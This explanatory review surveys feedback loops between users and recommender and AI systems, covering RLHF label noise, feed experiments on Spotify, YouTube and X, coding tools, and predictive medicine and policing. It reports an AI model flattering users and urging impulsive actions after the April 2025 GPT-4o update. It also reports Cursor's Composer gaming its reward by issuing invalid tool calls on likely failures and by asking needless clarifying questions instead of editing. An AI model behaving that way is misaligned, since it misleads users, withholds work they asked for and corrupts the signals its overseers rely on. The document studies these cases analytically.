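Developers can collect preferences from paid labellers instead of users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, labellers compare two answers and pick the better one, and a reward model learns from their picks. Picking either answer takes the same effort, but the labeller may still have no firm preference.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

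Real labelling platforms do not switch people's answers, so this does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong. The page made the switch hard to spot because it no longer showed the two answers side by side, and 40% of participants still showed some awareness that something was wrong. But people who can sincerely defend either answer probably had no strong preference to begin with.

Wu then randomly swapped labels in an existing dataset to measure the effect on a reward model. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the usual accuracy score by less than one percentage point, too little for most developers to notice. With half the labels swapped, picking the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than picking at random. Yet the highest score kept rising as the number of answers increased, so a developer watching those scores would think the system was improving.

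Real labellers' inconsistency is less random than Wu's swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that it was skewed in particular directions in two datasets. When they removed the least consistent labellers, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over more people reduces random noise but does not remove a bias that they share.

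### Clicks as messages

The people described so far accepted suggestions without much thought. Others think carefully about how the system will use their response. A listener may press "like" on a song she finds mediocre because she wants to hear more from that band. She is using the click to influence future recommendations, so it would be a mistake to treat it as her opinion of the song.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether people behave this way. The 657 people in the final sample listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some of them that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group pressed "like" or "dislike" 11.7 times on average, and the second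 group 6.4 times. Both groups heard songs from the same pool, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm.

The researchers also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations afterwards. These people pressed the two buttons 3.6 more times than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the system faster.

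Participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, but that probably doesn't fully explain the results. The instructions for people who were told that listening time mattered did not mention the buttons, yet these people used the buttons less than those who were told nothing about the algorithm. A bigger problem is that pressing "like" more often need not be misleading, since someone who learns that the button matters may report her true tastes more diligently.

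The survey after the experiment is better evidence that some clicks don't reflect what people like. One participant gave a song a thumbs-up to get more punk, but wrote, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar ones. About 47% described steering the algorithms they use in daily life, but this figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the replies ten times and the results varied widely.

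Users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin also click on or skip content to steer their feeds. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 of them for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* and proposed calling this behaviour "intentional implicit feedback". Some people also try to steer other people's feeds. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with content or avoided it to influence what others would see. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

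Such messages can help a recommender. The Blink-182 fan presumably gets more of the music she wants, and *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows mathematically that a platform can gain in the short run if its interests are close enough to the user's. The same records become a problem when the company uses them to design a different algorithm, because people chose those clicks to influence the old system and would have clicked differently under the new one. A less obvious signal, such as scrolling speed, works only until users find out and adjust their scrolling.

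People also respond to posts they object to. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values X users say they hold with the values expressed in posts they respond to. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Replies were far less likely to go to matching posts, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may bring more posts like it. The evidence on replies is thin because the sample contained only about 65, and the researchers did not test whether replying changes the feed.

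What people say they want differs from what their behaviour suggests. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had 806 Twitter users rate tweets selected by the platform's engagement-based ranking, along with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news feeds, found that feeds based on what people said they wanted resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than a random feed did.

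What people say they want is not necessarily a better guide than what they do, because they may give answers that make them look good or ask for things they would never read. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced anger and hostility but might also show people more of what they already agree with.

### When acceptance is good evidence

In some settings, acceptance does track something people value. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites research showing that programmers feel more productive when they accept a larger share of suggestions. Programmers can also check code by running it, which isn't possible with political prose. Besides acceptance, JetBrains records when programmers actively dismiss a suggestion, and its main measure is the share of finished code that came from completions.

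However, people can be more satisfied with an assistant without benefiting more from it. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) studied people who wrote about gratitude with an AI assistant. Those who accepted more suggestions had a somewhat better experience and felt less in control of the writing, but their well-being did not improve more than that of other participants.

There is also a good case that acceptance meant approval in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. When writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, 52% of the time they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. That is about a third of all cases, and the writers are the best authority on what they meant to say. Reading the paragraph may have moved their opinion towards it, as happened with autocomplete, but nothing in the experiment shows that it did.

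People also often accept a flaw in return for a benefit. They hire lawyers whose letters sound harsher than their own would, because those letters work. AI-assisted paragraphs seem to work too. In a follow-up experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, and gave 1.6 pence more on average to authors who had used AI. In another, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive than unassisted ones.

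Both advantages were largest where the AI had distorted most. Where it had distorted little, its paragraphs were no more persuasive than the writers' own. This may partly reflect the quality of the originals, since the AI distorted weak writing more than strong. But if the distortion itself persuades, the writer benefits while her readers form a less accurate picture of her and move further towards her position. A log of her choices does not show whether her readers would approve.

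## What records of deployed systems show

Most of the experiments on people lasted a single session, often with tools that researchers had built or manipulated. Companies' records cover millions of people using real products for months or years. But these records show only what people did with the system in place, so researchers need a point of comparison to determine what the system changed. Studies of real recommenders have reached conflicting conclusions partly because they used different comparisons.

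### Narrower listening on Spotify

One method is to compare two kinds of behaviour by the same person. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) used the records of more than 100 million Spotify users, who played songs about 70 billion times over 28 days in July 2019. They separated listening that users directed themselves, by searching or playing their own collections, from listening that an algorithm directed, such as personalised playlists and radio stations generated from one song.

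To measure variety, they used 850 million playlists to give every song a position in an abstract space, where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together. A listener's diversity is the spread of her songs around their average position. This measure distinguishes someone who alternates between two Beatles songs from someone who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant, which the Gini coefficient that Barlacchi and colleagues used in their simulation does not.

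Users typically listened to much more diverse music when they chose it themselves than when the algorithm did. Users whose listening became more diverse over time tended to move away from the algorithm. The first comparison is within each person, so it can't be explained by people with narrow tastes using recommendations more. But it may partly reflect what people want at the time, since they may start a radio station when they want an hour of similar songs. The change over time is also ambiguous, because a listener who becomes curious about jazz will probably start searching for it, and the new interest would then be the reason for using the algorithm less.

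Spotify has a commercial reason to care about listening diversity. Among people who played the same number of songs, those with the most diverse listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service, though this is only an association.

A randomised experiment removes the doubt about who chooses what and when. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analyses an experiment that Spotify ran for two weeks in spring 2019 with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For about half of the users, selected at random, a neural network chose the ten podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, gender and country.

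Personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 29%. The researchers estimate that the whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Among listeners, personalisation lowered the variety of each person's podcasts by 11.5%. Listeners with and without personalisation are not quite comparable, because personalisation drew in extra people, but the estimated drop for people who would have listened either way is almost the same, at 11.3%.

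Variety here means Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of a person's streams are in one category and rises as the streams spread over more. Spotify had 13 categories, and a podcast could belong to several. Someone who played one podcast tagged with four categories scores 1.39, while someone who played two podcasts, each tagged with a single, different category, scores 0.69. Some of the measured narrowing may therefore reflect how producers label their shows.

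Personalised recommendations increased the differences between listeners by 6%. This is the reverse of the "diversity paradox", in which each person's choices become more varied but the group's choices become less varied overall. Part of the increase probably comes from what the control group was shown. For example, every 27-year-old Danish woman in that group saw the same ten podcasts, so their choices were bound to overlap. Compared with randomly chosen podcasts, personalised recommendations might have appeared to make listeners' choices more alike. In an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher and lowered variety overall. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure could all explain why the two results disagree.

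The personalised shelf also affected what people played from other parts of the app, such as search. Streams from those parts rose by 10%, and each person's variety fell by 3%. After the experiment ended, the effects shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared.

That fading is weak evidence about long-term use. Spotify computed the recommendations once, before the experiment, and hid the shelf as soon as a user had streamed or followed any podcast. The experiment therefore measured the short-term effect of suggestions on choices, and Spotify did not feed those choices back into the model during the experiment.

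### What YouTube viewers would have seen

A person who watches far-right videos on YouTube may have found them because of the recommender or in spite of it. To tell the difference, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, created automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of 125 people, chosen from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. They took 93 of the histories from the roughly 1% dominated by far-right channels, because a random sample would have contained almost no such histories.

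For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One chose the top video in the sidebar each time, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real viewers watched. The gap was small for viewers of mainstream news and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Earlier research had found that people who watch several highly partisan videos in a row watch more of them later. In the bot experiment, that increase came from the viewers' own choices, because the recommender offered videos that were less partisan than the ones they chose.

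Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. This is good evidence against the fear that YouTube leads passive viewers to extremes. It is weaker evidence about active viewers, because the experiment compares real people with bots that accept every recommendation, and doesn't include people without a recommender.

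Suppose the sidebar shows nine moderate videos and one far-right video, and a viewer always clicks the far-right one. A bot that picks at random will watch far-right videos only a tenth of the time, so the recommender appears to have a moderating effect. But the viewer might never have found those videos without the sidebar. The researchers subtract the bot's partisanship score from the person's and call the difference preference, but the person's viewing already includes the recommendations she clicked. Years of earlier recommendations may also have partly shaped the tastes she started with.

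A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending what a person used to watch. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewing history, then switched to videos from a mainstream news viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 mainstream videos, regardless of how long the far-right history was. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 mainstream ones. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's change further.

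The mathematical models show a similar contrast between retraining only on recent choices and retraining on the whole record. The bots changed the feed only by watching different videos. They did not use YouTube's feedback controls, which other researchers have tested. A real viewer would also have to want to watch different videos, and the experiment cannot show whether recommendations make that less likely.

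The findings apply to YouTube after it changed its recommender in 2019. YouTube says the change cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The viewing histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

### Accounts that stay after the algorithm goes

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with real people, who, unlike bots, could be asked what they thought. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one, which listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people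 were switched to the algorithm, others were switched off it, and the rest kept the feed they had.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| At the end of the experiment | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Chose policy priorities that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
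| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The differences in the middle column are all unlikely to be due to chance, and none of those in the last column is distinguishable from zero. On a combined measure of political attitudes, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. It did not change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

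The researchers also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. The share of posts from news organisations was 26.7% in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, which had a larger share of posts from political activists and entertainers.

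People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. By accepting the algorithm's suggestions, they changed what they would see even without it, because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. At the end of the study, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched with those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Posts by conservative accounts were nine percentage points more common in the feeds of those who had switched, an increase of 60%.

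The size of that effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them probably came from the larger group that had started on the algorithmic feed.

Gauthier and colleagues use this result to explain why switching the algorithm off had no political effect. Long-time users of the algorithmic feed had already followed the accounts it promoted, and they kept following them after the switch. The same explanation could apply to a large earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers switched people to a chronological feed during the 2020 election and also found no change in their attitudes.

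But people who used the chronological feed before the experiment had actively chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more frequent users on average. The contrast between the two groups remained after adjustment for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might both lead people to choose the chronological feed and make them respond differently to an algorithm. The researchers also surveyed people while they were still supposed to be using their assigned feed, so the experiment did not test whether the opinions of those who had switched the algorithm on lasted once it was off again. A direct test would put new users on the algorithmic feed at random, later take half of them off it and keep surveying both halves about their opinions.

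The X experiment comes closer than the others to providing the consistent evidence Stray and colleagues asked for about what people see, what they engage with and what they think. It also shows a short loop that needs no retraining, in which the algorithm suggests an account, the person follows it and the account's posts fill more of the feed.

None of the three experiments could measure the longer loop, which runs through a model that all users share. Both groups on X received posts from the same platform, so anything its ranking model learned from a few thousand participants would have affected everyone, and probably only slightly. Spotify's recommendations were fixed in advance, and a few hundred bot accounts could hardly alter YouTube's model. To measure this loop, a company would have to split its users into separate populations, give each its own copy of the recommender, and let the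 copies retrain on their own users for months. Törnberg and colleagues did something similar with language models, but their users were synthetic.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, users' approval contributed to a version of ChatGPT that flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot. To please people, the new version praised them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

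In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers to sample prompts on correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

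OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but an example with invented scores shows how such a change can work. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-up has a weight of 10% and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when the weight passes one third, so a modest adjustment could noticeably change a model's behaviour even if users' tastes and both signals stay the same.

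Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version to compare it with the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. No test before launch measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users.

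The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of evidence the company had just used as a reward in training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their votes produces more flattery, and the next vote count makes this look like an improvement.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, monitoring that included user feedback had led OpenAI to conclude that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

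This was one round of a feedback loop. Votes on earlier versions helped train a new one, which then did well with users. Amplification over several rounds would have required OpenAI to train a successor on votes for the flattering version, and that successor to flatter people more. But OpenAI withdrew the model within days. No one can say how much of the change came from the votes, because the update also included more recent data and new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment.

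People may have caught the problem because it appeared so suddenly in a product that 500 million people used every week. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the same change spread over all five might have attracted less attention. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with a tendency they continue to enjoy. OpenAI's later commitment is broader because it lets testers' concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results are good.

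### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Finding evidence of several rounds requires records that span several versions of a model. Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a separate website. The site replaced its versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones during the year. If each new version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, the ideas in users' messages might become more alike, and this change might speed up whenever a new version arrived.

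The researchers first removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model then extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and the researchers arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad themes near the trunk. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch containing both. Two concepts about the same religious festival would share a small branch, while a festival and a tax may share only the trunk.

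The measure converts the size of that branch to a scale from 0 to 1:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log(T)

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number in the branch that a pair shares. In a tree of a million concepts, a diversity of 1 means every pair shares only the trunk. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, T/B is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

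Over the year, GPT-4 users' messages became significantly less diverse in value-laden concepts, while GPT-3.5 users' messages became significantly more diverse. When the researchers counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that some specialised work may have moved from one model to the other, but they do not think this can explain the difference in value-laden concepts. The rise among GPT-3.5 users might also reflect people finding more things to do with a chatbot.

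The more important test checks for changes on the dates when the website switched model versions. People's interests, the news and the mix of users usually change gradually, so a sudden change on those dates would suggest that the new model had something to do with it. The method looks for a bend in the trend, where diversity begins to fall faster or rise more slowly than before, although the paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity". On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which there were enough data.

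The researchers repeated the test with five other combinations of measure and data. The result was less certain for the second GPT-3.5 switch. Four of the six versions of the test showed no significant change, and in one of those four the estimated change was upward.

A change in who was using the site could also bend the overall trend. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the switches, accounting for time, language and other factors. Diversity was lower after the switches on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Both were on measures that the researchers treat as secondary because they ignore how closely topics are related. The result on the main measure narrowly missed significance. The agreement among the six measures is weaker evidence than six independent results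 would be, because all six use the same conversations and would tend to agree even if the pattern were due to chance.

If the bends are real, they would be evidence that a new model changes what people write to it, which is half of the loop. A new version may give longer or more uniform answers, and people's follow-up messages may stick closer to them. It may also be better at certain tasks, so people use it for those more often. Neither explanation requires the new version to have learned anything from earlier users. The researchers assume that other half of the loop. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so they rely on the site's users resembling ChatGPT's users in general.

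The analysis also covers messages rather than beliefs, and a fall in diversity is a much weaker condition than the lock-in in the same researchers' theorem. They call their evidence preliminary and say they do not yet know why the drops occur. They propose that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, or that outsiders use a browser extension to change the answers some people see.

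### Coding tools that learn within hours

Updates to GPT-4o arrived months apart, but some coding tools collect user responses and update their models several times a day. Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson and colleagues described its training on accepted and rejected suggestions. Their training method partly requires this speed, because it estimates how to improve a model from responses to that same model's suggestions. After an update, the old responses no longer fit the changed model, so engineers have to release each new version to users to learn how to make the next one.

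Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that they accepted about as many as before. If they had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept 38.4% of them, or about 30 again. Rejected suggestions would have fallen from 70 to 49. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the share of their code that comes from the model may not have grown. A rising acceptance rate therefore does not by itself show that a model's influence is growing.

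GitHub's Copilot has a comparable feature that proposes a programmer's next edit, though it was originally trained differently. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot’s next edit suggestions through custom model training*, GitHub explains that it first trained the model on finished code changes, but the result was too cautious and often did nothing. The company then trained the model on editing sessions recorded by internal volunteers. Later, a larger model graded the suggestions against written criteria to supply the reward signal.

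GitHub used data on users' acceptance at the end, when it chose which version to release. Its engineers train dozens of candidates a month and put the best into A/B tests that track how often people accept or hide suggestions. Over one summer, nearly 30 candidates failed to beat the current model. Under Pagan and colleagues' definition, such a model isn't in a feedback loop with its training data, because the data don't depend on its earlier suggestions. But if a company always releases the candidate that people accept most, its product can still drift towards whatever people accept, though more slowly. OpenAI partly followed the same rule when it decided to release the flattering GPT-4o.

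GitHub's published results for three releases also show why the acceptance rate can mislead. Each release is compared with the version before it, and the last column gives the product of the changes in the two rates.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

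The acceptance rate rose most with the November release, but programmers probably accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions in total. The company had made the model suggest less often after some users complained that it suggested too much, though others wanted more suggestions.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks, so its training needs signs of approval other than the Tab key. Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test, training on users' responses increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.3% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%. The training also produced two kinds of unwanted behaviour.

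Composer, Cursor's coding model, reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must be correctly formatted. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Failed tasks normally received a negative reward, but those with an invalid call received none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

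The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user to clarify the request instead of editing, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being good then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a question scores better even when the request is clear. Composer edited less and less until the engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

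Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to finish their work will object. Each trick then serves as a bug report. In both of their examples, though, the engineers had something definite to look for, an unambiguous error (a broken tool call) in one and a measurable fall in the number of edits in the other. If Composer instead came to favour one popular software library over an equally good rival, the code would run, users would keep it, and training would reward each case as a success.

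## Why a model's tendency may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong

People often can't look up whether a model's tendency is correct, as when a coding model prefers one of two good libraries. Sometimes a right answer exists, but acting on the suggestion hides it. In matters of taste, tone or emphasis, people have never agreed on a standard. A suggestion can also change the preferences of the person who is supposed to judge it.

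### When acting on a prediction hides its mistakes

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, their doctors withdraw care, and all 100 die. The hospital's records show that the model was 100% accurate, but it would have been right about only 80 patients if the doctors had continued care. Nobody observed what would have happened with care, which is the ground truth needed to judge the predictions. If the hospital retrains the model on its records, the next version learns that patients like these always die. A doctor who suspects otherwise will find no survivors in the records to support that suspicion.

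*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses a less extreme case. A medical centre gives radiotherapy only to the end-stage cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest, because it wants to spare the others the side effects. The model uses the tumour's growth rate and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

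The following invented figures show what could happen with 100 patients of each kind.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's ranking score | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The ranking score, a standard measure of how well a model distinguishes patients who survive from those who die, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Here the score goes up even though 20 more patients die, because the extra deaths occur in the group the model had ranked lower. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen, and in their simulations it did not require extreme treatment effects.

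A helpful model can also look worse after a hospital adopts it. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors use the model to find the high-risk patients and give them a drug that halves their risk, which prevents 15 heart attacks. The two groups' heart attack rates are now closer, so the model's ranking score falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Withdrawing the model because of the lower score would harm patients.

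In the radiotherapy example, the centre would get a warning if it compared the forecasts with actual survival rates, because the model forecast that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if such forecasts match the survival rates both before and after a hospital starts using them, the model has made no difference to anyone's outcome. But retraining would remove the warning, because the new model would forecast 20% survival, which would be exactly right for as long as the centre withheld the treatment. The retrained model would be stable in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, but it would also be harmful.

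Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers who don't have it. They object that guidance from American and European medical regulators focuses on monitoring predictive performance instead. Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and their cancer centre example is hypothetical. The paper therefore shows that the usual checks can miss this kind of harm, but not how often hospitals cause it.

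### Patrols and crime records

In the medical examples, a prediction changes what happens to the patient, but in predictive policing the crimes may happen anyway, and the prediction changes which of them the police record. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine one officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day, choosing at random in proportion to the incidents already recorded in each. If crime is equally common in both, the process is a Pólya urn, so chance and the initial records determine how the visits end up divided. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to the first neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the second, the second eventually gets all the visits.

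This happens because the number of new records depends on visits as well as on the crime rate. With equal visits, the second neighbourhood produces 11 new records for every 10 in the first. If visits then follow that ratio, the next round produces 121 for every 100. If a department used only the latest round of records, the ratio would grow by 10% each time, and after 25 rounds the second neighbourhood would account for 92% of the records.

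Whether that is a bias depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want police visits to be proportional to crime, which would give the second neighbourhood 52% of them. A department that only wanted to find as many offences as possible would have a reason to send the officer to the second neighbourhood every day. Under either goal, though, the file misrepresents the first neighbourhood, and if crime there doubled, the department might never find out.

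The team also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use from public health data. In one comparison, the simulation divided patrols between the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Based on the drug-use estimates, the neighbourhood with the most incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation moved towards sending it all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents made the result less extreme but still wrong, even though the simulation assumed that these reports were accurate and did not depend on where the police went.

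One remedy is to discard some of the incidents that officers find. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department ignores 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in the other. Two areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the data. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split, including with the prediction method used by PredPol, a commercial policing system. But the remedy works only if officers are equally likely to notice a given crime in either area. If they search more people per visit in one, they will find more crime there, and the filter won't correct for it.

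### Two sound programming libraries

A trial could show whether patients live longer without the model, and patrols sent out at random could show where crime is more common. There may be no similar test for whether a small web server should use Flask or FastAPI. Both are popular libraries (packages of ready-made code) for the programming language Python, and either will do for many projects.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models 100 times each for the initial code of a web server. Flask appeared in 88% of the responses and FastAPI in 9%. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Their choices were very similar. On 525 benchmark tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. They used pandas, a library for working with tables of data, in 58% of the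 tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions.

FastAPI and Polars were gaining stars, a kind of public bookmark, faster than their rivals on the code-sharing site GitHub. This measures momentum, which doesn't give any particular programmer a reason to switch. The study's other comparison has a similar weakness. The numerical library NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it, but a reference solution is only one correct way to do a task. The researchers had also told the models to use an external library, though other wordings produced similar preferences.

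The evidence of bias is better for programming languages, because there the researchers named a standard for judging the models' choices. They described five projects that need high performance, such as a trading platform that must react quickly, for which programmers generally prefer faster languages than Python. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When asked to rank languages for the same projects, the models put the language they used most in first place in only 7 of the 40 cases. Even so, a programmer who wants a quick first draft might be happy with Python, which is easy to write and read.

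Following a model's preference can also be sensible because the model may write better code with the library it prefers. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, a 2025 paper on how well models know different libraries, points out that choosing a library the model handles badly means more debugging, which uses up some of the time the model saves. If a model writes better Flask than FastAPI, that is a good reason to accept Flask.

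The tendency can still matter in aggregate. Suppose programmers left to themselves would split evenly between Flask and FastAPI, but 60% accept the model's suggestion, which is Flask about 90% of the time. Flask then gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74% of new projects. Nobody has received a bad suggestion, but FastAPI has lost nearly half its new users, some of whom would have reported bugs, written tutorials and published code that later models learn from. A security flaw in Flask would also affect about three quarters of new projects instead of half. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) warns of a similar cycle among programming languages, in which models support popular languages better because those languages dominate the training data.

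Instead of always suggesting Flask, a model could choose at random between two equally good libraries. Each programmer would be served just as well, and both libraries would keep their users. The objection to always suggesting Flask is therefore about the pattern across thousands of users, which a programmer cannot notice from one reasonable suggestion.

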